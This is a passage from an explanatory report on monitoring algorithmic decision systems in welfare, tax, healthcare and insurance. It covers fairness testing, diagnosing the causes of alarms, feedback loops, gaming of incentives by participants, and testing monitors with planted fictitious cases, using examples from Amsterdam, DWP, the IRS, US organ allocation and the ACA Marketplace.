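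In a simple version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets 10% of her current money on each pair of applicants, one from each group. She wins that amount if the system approves the applicant from group A and refuses the one from group B, and loses it if the system does the reverse. If both applicants get the same answer, her money doesn't change. When the approval rates are equal, she is as likely to win as to lose, so raising an alarm when she reaches $20 again limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

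If the true approval rates are 60% and 55%, she wins on 27% of pairs and loses on 22%, and needs about 1,200 pairs on average to reach $20. With rates of 60% and 50% and a stake of 20%, she needs only about 300. The main practical advantage over a fixed sample is that the operator can detect a large gap early, without having to guess its size in advance.

At rates of 60% and 55%, a gambler who staked half her money on every pair would gradually go broke, even though she was betting on the right group. Chugg and colleagues therefore use the results of earlier pairs to adjust the stake and the group it favours. Learning the right stake takes time, so a real test will usually need more pairs than these figures suggest.

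The gambler can bet on error rates instead of approval rates. If the operator pairs only applicants whom an audit has shown to be entitled, the gambler is betting on whether the system wrongly refuses one group more often. The method also works when the audited cases are not a simple random sample, as long as the operator knows each case's chance of selection. The guarantee still holds if the operator changes the model or the audit policy partway through.

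To avoid alarms over gaps too small to matter, the operator can set a tolerated gap and have the gambler bet that the real gap is larger.

### Amsterdam's corrected model

Continuous testing matters because a model that looks fair before launch can treat people differently once it is running. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes one such model, Smart Check, which Amsterdam built to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city trained the model on past investigations and left nationality and gender out of the inputs.

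The model did not use nationality as an input, but in the city's tests it still wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities more often than others. Other inputs can carry much of the same information as nationality. The developers then reweighted the training data, which changes how much each past case counts, until the difference in wrongful flags largely disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The city ended the project instead of correcting the model again.

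The new bias could have several causes. The people caseworkers had previously investigated were not a random sample of applicants, so balancing the errors among them didn't guarantee balance among new applicants. Reweighting by nationality also does nothing to protect women. Chance may have contributed too, because a pilot of a few months produces few wrongful flags in each group. A longer pilot could have shown whether it did, but would have exposed more applicants to unjustified investigations.

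The city deserves credit for measuring wrongful flags by group in live use and for acting on the result. If it had relied on its pre-pilot test, it would have believed the problem was solved.

### The British advances model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* records that DWP has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to flag advance requests that may be fraudulent. A member of staff then decides whether to pay.

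DWP at first reported no "immediate concerns" about fairness but did not publish its analysis. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised this omission. The campaign group later obtained a February 2024 version through a freedom of information request. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, that version showed statistically significant disparities for every characteristic examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

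DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a new assessment published in July, covers the year to March 2025. For each group, it reports how often the model referred a request to staff and how often staff then refused the advance, which it counts as a correct referral. Each figure is relative to a comparison group, so 2.00 means twice as often.

| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct |
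|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest problem is with people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them almost three times as often, although the referrals were much less likely to be correct. For people aged 66 and over, the referral ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP accepts that the model is not working as well as it should for the older groups.

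Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as referrals of UK nationals. That can happen if fraud is more common among requests in that group, though DWP points out that fraudsters often misstate their circumstances, so a false claim may only appear to come from a foreign national. Even so, honest people in the group are more likely to be wrongly referred. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 UK nationals and 30 of those referrals are correct. It would then refer 227 of every 10,000 non-UK nationals, of which about 66 would be correct. That leaves 161 people wrongly referred, compared with 70 among UK nationals.

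DWP's treatment of couples is the least convincing part of the assessment. Two ratios compare couples with single people, one for how often the model refers them and one for how often those referrals are correct. Because both are below 1, the department calls the result consistent and counts it as a good outcome, but this ignores the size of the ratios. The model refers couples nearly as often as single people, but the referrals are only a quarter as likely to be correct. If the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from single people and 30 of those referrals are correct, it would wrongly refer 70 requests from single people and 77 of every 10,000 from couples. Couples would be wrongly referred more often than single people whenever more than about 21% of single people's referrals are correct. The published figures don't include that percentage, so outsiders can't tell whether this is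 happening.

The assessment also does not compare how often the model misses fraud in each group. DWP has some data that could help, because it sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk.

The department concludes overall that there are "minimal concerns" of discrimination. It says that a person always makes the decision, that honest claimants whom the model refers wait a median of one day longer, and that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as random selection. It has promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. The short delay limits the harm, although the median does not show how long the longest delays were.

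The human decision is a safeguard for claimants, but it is also the ground truth for the fairness analysis. If staff are more willing to refuse advances to foreign nationals, the model's referrals of foreign nationals will appear more accurate than they are. DWP mixes in control cases and does not tell staff which requests the model referred. This should stop staff from deferring to the model, but they could still share its bias. An independent check of some refusals would be a stronger test.

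Small numbers will limit any such analysis. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, which is only about 2,300 a year to divide among all the groups.

In August 2026, the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) cites confidential evidence from DWP as assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that European citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. Leaving nationality out of the model doesn't establish that European citizens face no increased risk. Amsterdam's model didn't use nationality either, and in DWP's own figures non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be referred.

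DWP has since begun to test AI on a larger part of the benefit. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the new model identifies existing Universal Credit claims for review, and DWP says staff will make all decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims such models referred for investigation each year, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

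That answer may be accurate, since a review of a claim is not the same as a fraud investigation. But a needless review can still harm a claimant, so DWP should measure referrals by group during the test. It could also review some randomly chosen claims to get a baseline for each group before the model's selections shape the data.

### When nobody records the group

Of the characteristics protected by British equality law, DWP measured only age in its 2025 assessment. Claimants can answer questions about their ethnicity, sex and other characteristics, but DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group respond, and too few of the claimants flagged by the model had answered. The rule helps DWP avoid drawing conclusions from an unrepresentative sample, but it also means that the assessment can't reveal even a large racial bias.

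The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same difficulty because tax returns don't ask about race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, then used these probabilities to compare audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers.

The obvious method is to label everyone with a probability above some cut-off as Black, but this puts many people in the wrong group. Elzayn and colleagues instead used two estimates that err in opposite directions under certain conditions. An invented example with two areas of 1,000 people each shows how they work:

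| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who are Black | 80% | 20% |
| Audit rate for Black residents | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Audit rate for other residents | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Audit rate for all residents | 2.1% | 1.2% |

The analyst knows only the first and last rows. The true audit rate is 2.24% for Black residents and 1.06% for other residents, a gap of 1.18 percentage points.

The first estimate counts each resident of area 1 as 80% Black and 20% not, and each resident of area 2 as 20% Black and 80% not. This gives average audit rates of 1.92% for Black residents and 1.38% for others, a gap of 0.54 points. The gap is too small because the method assigns everyone in an area the same audit rate, which hides any difference between Black and other residents within that area.

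The second estimate fits a straight line through the two areas and extends it to an area where everyone is Black and one where nobody is. The audit rate rises by 0.9 points as the Black share rises by 60 percentage points, which implies a gap of 1.5 points. This is too large because it attributes to race the extra audits that everyone in area 1 faces.

The truth lies between the two estimates if Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and if, within each racial group, audits are more common among people with higher probabilities. Elzayn and colleagues checked both conditions using North Carolina voter records, in which people had stated their own race, but that state's voters may differ from the country's taxpayers.

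The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although its selection process did not use race. Even the lower estimate is a large disparity, so uncertainty about individual taxpayers' race doesn't undermine the main finding. If the estimates had been 0.9 and 1.5, that uncertainty would have mattered much more, because the analyst could not have told which group was audited more.

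Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. To see whether differences in tax compliance could explain it, Elzayn and colleagues used the results of random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which of these claimants to audit. Selecting for the largest amounts of unpaid tax would not have led to Black claimants being audited more often than other claimants.Aiming to avoid fruitless audits, or to find only wrongly claimed credits, tended to result in more frequent audits of Black claimants. The disparity therefore seems to depend heavily on what the IRS designed its selection system to find.

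In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own initial research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates than expected from their share of the population. The agency later said it would substantially reduce audits focused on the credit.

An operator that copies this method should use the probabilities only to estimate averages, never to decide individual cases. It should also expect the estimates to be less accurate for some groups than others. Names and addresses are poor predictors of disability, for example, and of race in a mixed neighbourhood where most people share the same surnames. A voluntary survey of a random sample of participants, with the answers held separately from the allocation data, would check the estimates directly. DWP could use one to examine ethnicity without waiting for 70% of all flagged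 claimants to answer its questionnaire, provided it followed up the people who didn't reply.

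## Finding the cause of an alarm and choosing a response

An alarm shows that something has changed, but rarely shows the cause. A rise in hardship claims could come from a faulty data import, a reworded form, a recession or false reports, and the remedy for one of these can make another worse. An operator should check its own data and software first, because those checks take little effort and because blaming participants for the operator's mistake would do serious harm.

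### Four comparisons, in order

| Possible cause | Comparison that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Data fault | The same cases in a second record, such as the original forms |
| Software or rule change | The same inputs run through the old and new versions |
| Real change in the population | Figures on a similar population that someone gathered for another purpose |
| Gaming | Participants without the incentive, then fresh verification of a random sample |

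The Colombian study compared the poverty census with surveys that brought respondents no benefit. The Danish study compared applicants who could gain from a new address with applicants who could not, because a real change in moving habits should have affected both groups.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend that hospitals investigate a decline with a cause-and-effect diagram, which groups possible causes into branches. They also advise staff who monitor a model to follow announcements of new hospital policies so they can anticipate some changes.

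More than one cause can contribute to the same alarm. Suppose a housing office gives priority to overcrowded households, and the share of applicants who claim to be overcrowded rises from 20% to 32% in a year. The year before, hardly any claims were false.

1. The office compares its database with the original forms and finds that it counted some overcrowded households twice. Without the duplicates, the share is 30%.
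2. A new form counts babies as household members. Under the old definition, the share would be 27%.
3. A national survey, whose answers bring nobody a home, shows that overcrowding among similar households rose from 20% to 24%.
4. Inspectors visit 300 randomly chosen households that claimed to be overcrowded and find 30 that are not, under either definition. Since 30% of applicants make the claim, false claims account for 3 points.

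The rise of 12 points therefore consists of 2 from duplicates, 3 from the form, 4 from a real change and 3 from false claims. The office would have missed the false claims if it had stopped at the duplicates. If it had started by suspecting applicants, it might have blamed them for all 12 points. Real figures seldom add up this neatly, and a large remainder means the office has missed a cause or chosen a poor comparison.

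### When success looks like error

Sometimes the system itself causes the real change, because its predictions influence what they predict. This is called performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video that people watch because a website predicted they would like it and displayed it prominently. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted it would be clear. Gaming can be a form of performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of bank customers who change their finances to get a better credit score.

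When a system directs help to the people most at risk and the help works, the system's predictions look wrong. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with a model that predicts which hospital patients will need to return within 30 days. Doctors can reduce a patient's risk by scheduling an early follow-up appointment.

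In this invented version, the hospital has 1,000 patients and 200 appointments, and an appointment halves a patient's risk. The model correctly predicts what would happen without an appointment.

| Risk group | Patients | Return if nobody gets an appointment | Return if the high-risk group gets them | Return if the medium-risk group gets them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (40%) | 200 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
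| Medium (25%) | 200 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Low (5%) | 600 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 120 | 135 |

The hospital gives the appointments to the high-risk group, and only 20% of that group are readmitted. On a monitor that compares predictions with outcomes, the model will appear to overstate their risk by a factor of two, because the appointments prevented 40 readmissions. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, the new version will rank the medium-risk group (25%) above the high-risk group (20%), and the appointments will go to the medium-risk group instead. Readmissions will rise from 120 to 135, and the next retraining will move the appointments back.

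As Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out, the more effective such a model is, the faster its performance will appear to decline.

The hospital could make the predictions accurate again by including the effect of the appointments, so that the model predicts 20% for the high-risk group. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible, however they affect the outcomes, but that they are often undesirable. Here, a correct prediction of 20% would hide why these patients need the appointments.

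Feedback can also make a bad model look good. An emergency doctor may be more willing to readmit a patient the model marked as high-risk, which helps the prediction come true. Feng, Phillips and colleagues describe a similar problem in policing, where a program retrained on recorded crime can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

### Measuring a model that changes its outcomes

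Feng, Phillips and colleagues think the best approach statistically is to withhold the predictions for a random subset of patients, but they caution that hospitals need to examine the ethics. In the readmission paper, Feng and colleagues also consider randomising the treatment with known probabilities. Suppose each of the 200 high-risk patients has a 90% chance of an appointment. About 20 will get none, and about 8 of those will return. Each of the 8 represents 10 patients (1/0.1), so the hospital estimates that 80 of the 200 would have returned without help, as the model predicted.

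Withholding these appointments causes about four extra readmissions, but giving the 20 spare appointments to medium-risk patients could prevent two or three. The sample is also small. If 8 of the 20 patients are readmitted, the true risk could be anywhere from about 19% to 61%, so the hospital would need to combine results over many months.

If a hospital won't randomise, it can monitor only the untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment hasn't changed. Their average error rate is misleading because most of them are low-risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the hospital can instead compare predictions with outcomes at each level of predicted risk. This works if doctors choose whom to treat using only information the monitor also has, or if any bias from their other reasons for treating stays constant.

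For example, doctors might notice and treat the sickest of the patients with a predicted risk of 40%, so that only 30% of the untreated ones return. If the return rate among untreated patients later rises to 45%, the risk for the whole group has also risen by 15 points, provided the doctors' choices still create the same 10-point gap. The method becomes slow when doctors trust the model too much, because they leave very few high-risk patients untreated. The hospital also has to keep its monitoring data separate from the data it uses to update the model.

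In the readmission paper's simulations, a monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest in some settings and one of the slowest in others. Part of its speed came from the feedback, which had lowered the figure it tracked before any real decline. Among the monitors that allowed for treatment, the most sensitive one looked for over-confident predictions in any subgroup, but it may also raise an alarm over a very small subgroup or a model that was never accurate. Randomising sped up detection when the decline affected patients with appointments, but slowed it when the decline affected those without.

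An operator may also want to know whether its decisions are causing a drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tests this by ignoring the model and alternating the answers on a fixed schedule. One group of cases gets "yes" and another "no" for a set period, and then they swap. If a group grows whenever it gets a particular answer, the answers are probably causing the growth, because an outside cause such as a recession would not follow the schedule.

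In tests on artificial data, the method detected feedback more reliably when each period was longer, and it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. An operator can't refuse benefits to whole groups on a schedule, so the method suits only low-stakes decisions, such as the order in which a website lists jobs. Applying the schedule to a small share of cases would do less harm but make the feedback harder to detect.

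### More heart devices after a rule change

In October 2018 the American organ network began sorting heart patients into six priority tiers instead of three. The second most urgent tier, status 2, included patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a device inserted into the main artery that inflates and deflates to help the heart. *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023) reports that the share of patients with a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13% to nearly 40%.

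If the cause was gaming, doctors gave patients pumps to move them up the list when drugs would have been enough. People who commented on the plan in 2016 had warned of this, because a balloon pump is easier to insert than other devices. Unlike a false address, the pump is real, so an inspector would have to check whether the patient needed it, not just whether it was there.

*Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) provides a comparison with hospitals that lacked the incentive. Its patients had heart failure that had led to shock, meaning that the heart could not pump enough blood. At seven American transplant centres, the share given temporary heart devices, including balloon pumps, rose from 25.4% to 42.6%. At seven other hospitals, which were either Canadian or did no transplants, it barely changed, from 24.5% to 24.1%. Better technology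 should have increased use at both kinds of hospital. However, the samples are small, and the difference between the two changes, about 18 percentage points, has a 95% range from roughly −1 to 36.

In *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020) sorted people who joined the list in the winter before the change into the new tiers, then compared them with people who joined a year later. The later group's share in status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than expected. Requests for exceptions to the usual criteria also rose by 12 points, but this is weaker evidence of gaming because *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* finds that patients with exceptions were in roughly the right tiers, judging by their death rates.

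There are also innocent explanations. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* notes that the policy was meant to favour sicker patients, and that newer technology may keep some patients who would once have become too ill well enough for a transplant. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* adds that balloon pumps are easy to use and that some patients can walk with them while they wait. A temporary device may also make more sense when doctors expect a heart to arrive within days.

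Patients with balloon pumps die on the waiting list at a rate closer to that of status 3 patients than to that of other status 2 patients. This is consistent with gaming, but a feedback loop could produce the same result, since the pump and a quick transplant both reduce the risk of dying on the list. In one study that Carmack cites, status 2 patients waited a median of only six days.

The network also checked how many patients had first tried inotropes, drugs that help the heart muscle pump. Of 2,206 status 2 registrations with a balloon pump, 16.8% had an earlier form that listed these drugs, while a second set of records showed adequate drug treatment for 34.7%. Carmack concludes that between 65% and 83% would not have qualified under a rule that required the drugs first. But the two sources differ by a factor of two, so the higher figure partly reflects what the forms captured. The rule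 also did not exist yet, so doctors who didn't meet it weren't necessarily gaming the system.

The new policy very probably increased the use of balloon pumps, but nobody knows how many of the extra pumps were unnecessary. Independent cardiologists could estimate this by reviewing randomly chosen medical records from before and after the change, without seeing the date or the patient's tier.

The committee in charge considered moving balloon pumps to status 3, but a subcommittee rejected this because it would harm patients for whom a pump is the best treatment. Hospitals must instead show that drugs failed first, except in emergencies and certain other cases. To keep a patient in status 2, they must show every 14 days that the patient still can't manage without the pump. The rule also covers similar devices, so that hospitals can't switch to another one to avoid it. According to OPTN/SRTR,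 the board approved the rule in December 2023 and it took effect in September 2025, nearly seven years after the original change. A smaller incentive remains, because a hospital could give the drugs mainly to document that they failed.

### Patients who could receive no offers

Transplant centres can limit which donors they will accept for each patient. In October 2025 one centre reported that four of its heart patients had a minimum donor age of 98 and a maximum of 99, so they would receive no offers. HRSA (2025) told the network in a letter that December that the same setting had appeared in over 700 active registrations at 16 centres during 2024 and 2025. HRSA had also searched for other implausible limits, such as an adult who could accept only donors under 20, and found 104 registrations at 32 centres on a single day.

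The practice looks like gaming because the patients built up waiting time, which can count towards priority, while they were unable to accept an organ. They might later overtake people who had been available throughout. In a 2024 investigation, all the centres that responded said they had blocked offers so that patients would build up waiting time.

The innocent explanation is that the centres were following the network's advice. In April 2020, because of COVID-19, the network recommended using the ages 98 and 99 for patients who should temporarily receive no offers. Five of the nine centres in the investigation cited this advice, which stayed on the network's website until at least September 2024. HRSA was not aware of any later guidance on whether centres could continue the practice.

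The centres' intent is clear, but whether this was gaming depends on whether patients who are temporarily too ill for a transplant are entitled to waiting time, and the network had no policy on this. The most likely cause is therefore an emergency rule that nobody withdrew. Auditors could look for abuse by checking the medical records of a random sample of the blocked patients. Evidence of a temporary illness would support the centre's explanation, while evidence that the patient did not yet need an organ would count against it. Some of the other limits, such as a maximum donor weight below 30 kg for an adult, may just be typing errors.

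The practice can also hurt the patients it is supposed to help. At one centre, two patients stayed blocked for longer than intended because a staff absence interrupted the usual checks.

HRSA asked the network to decide when patients should accrue waiting time without receiving offers, and to consider adding limits or warnings to its software. Limits alone might not work, because a donor weight range of 31 to 42 kg would pass HRSA's search but still rule out nearly all adult donors. If the network decides that patients who are temporarily too ill for a transplant should accrue waiting time, a separate status for them would remove the reason to block offers through donor criteria.

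### Choosing a response

If a data or software fault caused the alarm, the operator should fix the fault and rerun the affected decisions. If the population has really changed, the operator may need to retrain the model. If the predictions look wrong because the help worked, the operator should change the monitor and leave the model alone. Choosing a response to gaming is harder, because every response affects honest participants and changes the figures that later alarms depend on.

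| Response | Effect on the baseline | Effect on honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the input | Claims fall, partly because some true ones lack proof | More paperwork and delay, and some lose valid claims |
| Drop the input | Old and new scores are no longer comparable | People whose need only that input revealed lose priority |
| Retrain the model | Gamed data can become the new normal | The same true report earns them less |
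| Randomise near the cut-off | The old pattern of winners and losers near the cut-off disappears | Some with stronger claims lose out, but there is less pressure to exaggerate |
| Penalise false reports | Reports fall, possibly including true ones | Some face false accusations or are afraid to claim |

Checking a gamed input against other evidence is usually the best first response, because it keeps useful information in the system. Dropping the input is better when it adds little or nobody can check it. In either case, the operator should record the date of the change and keep the figures from before the gaming began, so that it doesn't mistake the gamed period for normal behaviour.

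Retraining penalizes honest participants for other people's false reports. Suppose 100 applicants truthfully report a disability and 50 others start to report one falsely. A model retrained on audited cases will learn that only two-thirds of these reports are true, and will give all of them less weight. Honest applicants then have a reason to exaggerate something else.

Repeated retraining may eventually settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, under certain mathematical conditions, each round multiplies the model's distance from a stable point by at most εβ/γ. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly the training responds to a shift in the data, and γ how sharply the training error curves upwards around the best model. If the ratio is below 1, the model converges. A stable model is the best one for the data it has helped to create, but another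 model might do better. In the hospital example, retraining never settles, because a small change in the risk scores can move all 200 appointments at once.

A lottery near the cut-off can remove the incentive to exaggerate without any checking. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) analyses participants who can inflate their scores at a cost. Suppose a training place is worth $1,000 to every applicant, each point of inflation costs $100, and there are enough places for everyone with a true score of at least 50. Under a strict ranking, people just below 50 inflate their scores, so those just above have to do the same to stay ahead. This continues until winning takes a score of 60, which would cost someone with a true score of 50 the full $1,000. The same people win as if everyone had been honest, but many have wasted money.

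Now suppose the chance of a place rises steadily from 0% at a score of 45 to 100% at 55, or 10 percentage points for each point of score. An extra point is worth $100 and costs $100, so inflating the score no longer makes a profit.

| True score | Average gain under strict ranking | Average gain with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | $0 | $200 |
| 52 | $200 | $700 |
| 58 | $800 | $1,000 |

Everyone with a true score between 45 and 60 is better off on average. If applicants are spread evenly across these scores, the average true score of the winners between 45 and 55 falls only from 52.5 to 51.7. A narrower lottery, from 48 to 52, would make each point worth $250, so people would still pay $100 for it. Li and Qiu prove that randomising only enough to reduce inflation without eliminating it is never best. They find that when there is one prize and many applicants, the benefit comes from randomising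 among the very strongest.

The model assumes that inflating a score costs everyone the same amount per point and that the operator knows this cost. Someone whose friend issues false certificates may pay less and would still cheat. The lottery's advantage also comes from saving applicants money, which does not answer the earlier objection to drawing lots for donor organs.

Penalties make inflation more expensive. If expected fines raised the cost from $100 to $200 a point, the race under strict ranking would stop at 55 instead of 60, and applicants would spend half as much on it in total. But a fine requires proof that a particular participant made a false report, and a statistical alarm can't provide that. A fine also requires a clear rule, and fining the transplant centres for using the ages 98 and 99 would punish some of them for following the network's own published advice.

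## Testing the monitors with planted cases

An operator can trace an alarm to its cause, but can't tell from a lack of alarms that nobody is cheating. People may be cheating in a way the monitor can't detect, or a software update may have cut off its data months ago. To judge what a lack of alarms means, the operator needs to know the monitor's detection rate, and the most direct way to measure it is with planted cases. The operator fabricates cases with a known fault, puts them through the live system and counts how many the monitor flags.

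### Why silence proves so little

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, also runs the federal Marketplace, where people in most American states buy private health insurance, usually with a subsidy. Insurers pay brokers for each person they enrol, and some brokers enrol people or switch their plans without asking them. CMS reports that complaints about this practice fell by 31%, from 180,750 in the first ten months of 2024 to 124,533 in the same months of 2025, and treats the fall as progress.

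Complaints also fall when fewer victims find out, and many may not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) that CMS does not tell people when a broker enrols them or changes their plan, apart from sending a notice about eligibility. Even that notice may not arrive, because some applications list dummy contact details or the broker's own. People on free plans also get no bill to alert them. The number of complaints that CMS confirmed rose more than fourfold between 2023 and 2025. That is compatible with a fall in the last year, but neither figure includes victims who never complained.

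Dividing the number of cases a monitor found by its detection rate gives an estimate of the total. If a monitor found 45 false claims last year, there were about 50 in total if its detection rate is 90%, but about 450 if the rate is 10%. Random audits can also reveal missed cases, though finding a few rare faults may take thousands of audits. A planted case needs no investigation, because the operator already knows what is wrong with it.

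### Fictitious applicants for health insurance

GAO has used planted cases to test the Marketplace's subsidy, which the government pays directly to insurers. The subsidy cost nearly $124 billion in 2024, for about 19.5 million people. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives the preliminary results.

In October 2024, investigators applied for the subsidy on behalf of four fictitious people, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued and stating incomes that qualified. They submitted two applications through the Marketplace's website, HealthCare.gov, and two by telephone through brokers. They found one broker on the website's list and the other by clicking on an advertisement that seemed to offer monthly cash. They followed instructions as an ordinary applicant would, and sometimes sent counterfeit documents.

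The Marketplace approved all four for November and December and paid insurers about $2,350 a month for them. Several controls had failed:

| Control | What it should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Identity questions on the website | Ask about details in the applicant's credit report | Both applicants failed, then passed by sending fake identity documents |
| Identity check through brokers | Confirm who the applicant is | Nobody asked either applicant for identity documents |
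| Social Security check on brokers' applications | Block numbers that it can't verify | It flagged both numbers, but the brokers got the applications through by phoning the call centre |
| Matching with government records | Request documents when records don't agree | One applicant got no request, and another got none about her Social Security number |
| Review of documents | Establish whether the claim is true | It accepted fake proof of citizenship, and confirmed one income from documents that GAO had never sent |

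The Social Security check failed even though the software flagged both invalid numbers. The brokers then called the Marketplace's staff, without the applicants on the line, and submitted the applications anyway. A test of the software alone would have missed this failure, so an operator should plant a case at the start of the process and follow it to the final decision.

The 2024 tests could not show whether the Marketplace would eventually have caught the fake applicants, because the deadlines for the missing documents fell after the end of the year. In 2025 GAO ran longer tests, seeking coverage for 20 fictitious people, including the four from 2024. The Marketplace initially approved 19. GAO gave up on the twentieth when the broker stopped responding, so that failure isn't evidence that a control worked. The Marketplace later cancelled one enrolment because proof of citizenship never arrived.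 In September 2025 the other 18 still had coverage, at a cost of over $10,000 a month.

GAO got similar results in its tests for 2014 to 2016. It reported in September 2016 that nearly all its fictitious applicants had kept their coverage after sending fake documents or none. The later results are therefore unlikely to be due only to investigators applying in an unusually bad month.

### What 18 out of 20 can support

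With 18 successes in 20 tries, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68%, there would be 18 or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99%, 18 or fewer would be about as rare.

It is fairer to calculate the detection rate without the abandoned application, as one cancellation among 19 approvals. That is 5%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 26%. Even this small test shows that the controls would miss most fakes like these.

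GAO warns that its results cannot be generalised to the people enrolled in the Marketplace. Eighteen of its 20 fake applications got through, but this does not show what share of enrollees are fake, and a broker with stolen identities might succeed more or less often. The interval allows only for chance. It also treats the 20 applications as independent, although one team wrote them all and four of the applicants were already enrolled. Some of the results are also out of date, because the four applications in 2024 used a special enrolment period for people on low incomes, which CMS ended in August 2025.

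Estimating how many enrolments are false requires evidence beyond planted cases. GAO found over 29,000 Social Security numbers in the Marketplace's records that were each used for more than a year's worth of subsidised coverage within 2023. One number appeared on more than 125 policies. Some of these cases may be typing errors, and CMS lets a second person enrol under the same number so that a victim of identity theft can still get insurance.

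In *ACA Exchange Enrollment in 2026*, a health department brief, Nelson, Malani and colleagues estimate that 2.6 million improper or unknowing enrolments remain. They start with the growth in enrolment since 2019, then subtract 6.1 million people who they think moved from other kinds of coverage and 2.9 million enrolments that they credit the government with ending or blocking. If 7.1 million people had moved instead, the estimate would be 1.6 million. The planted cases make a large number plausible but don't confirm this estimate.

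### The agency's reply

GAO said in July 2026 that its undercover investigation was still ongoing. Its report on brokers that month recommended that CMS verify people's consent, restrict brokers' access to their records, notify them of changes and periodically review whether the new controls work. The health department agreed and is preparing to require a confirmation, such as a one-time passcode, before a broker can act for someone. KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Blames Fraud Crackdown For ACA Coverage Drop* (2026) quotes CMS committing to block brokers' applications that lack a Social Security number. *Shopping for an ACA Plan This Year?* (Appleby, 2026) reports that applicants for 2027 also face additional identity checks. A new round of planted cases could show whether a broker can still get past these controls by phoning the call centre.

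GAO looked at three states that run their own marketplaces and already use passcodes. Officials in two of them said that unauthorised enrolment was not a significant problem. They may be right, but here too nobody has given the monitoring's detection rate, so a lack of detected cases doesn't show that few occurred.

Planted fakes can also push an operator towards flagging too many genuine applications, because a monitor that flags every application has a detection rate of 100%. In August 2026, CMS cancelled the coverage of about 760,000 people after concluding that their enrolments were unauthorised. *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans* (Appleby, 2026) reports that CMS has since reinstated a small number of them, and that critics wonder how many others lost coverage because they didn't open a letter or answer a call. If 1% of the cancellations were wrong, 7,600 people would have lost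 coverage by mistake. CMS was examining another 419,000 sign-ups in October.

An operator should therefore also plant honest cases that are unusual enough that the monitor might flag them by mistake, such as a family that has moved twice in a year or an applicant who takes three weeks to answer letters. The share that the monitor flags is an estimate of its false alarm rate for people in that position.

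### How many cases to plant

If a monitor catches every planted case, its operator needs 29 cases to claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. A monitor with a true detection rate of r would catch n cases in a row with probability rⁿ. At a rate of 90%, that probability is 5.2% for 28 cases and 4.7% for 29, so 29 is the smallest number that brings it below 5%.

| Detection rate to support | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
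|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
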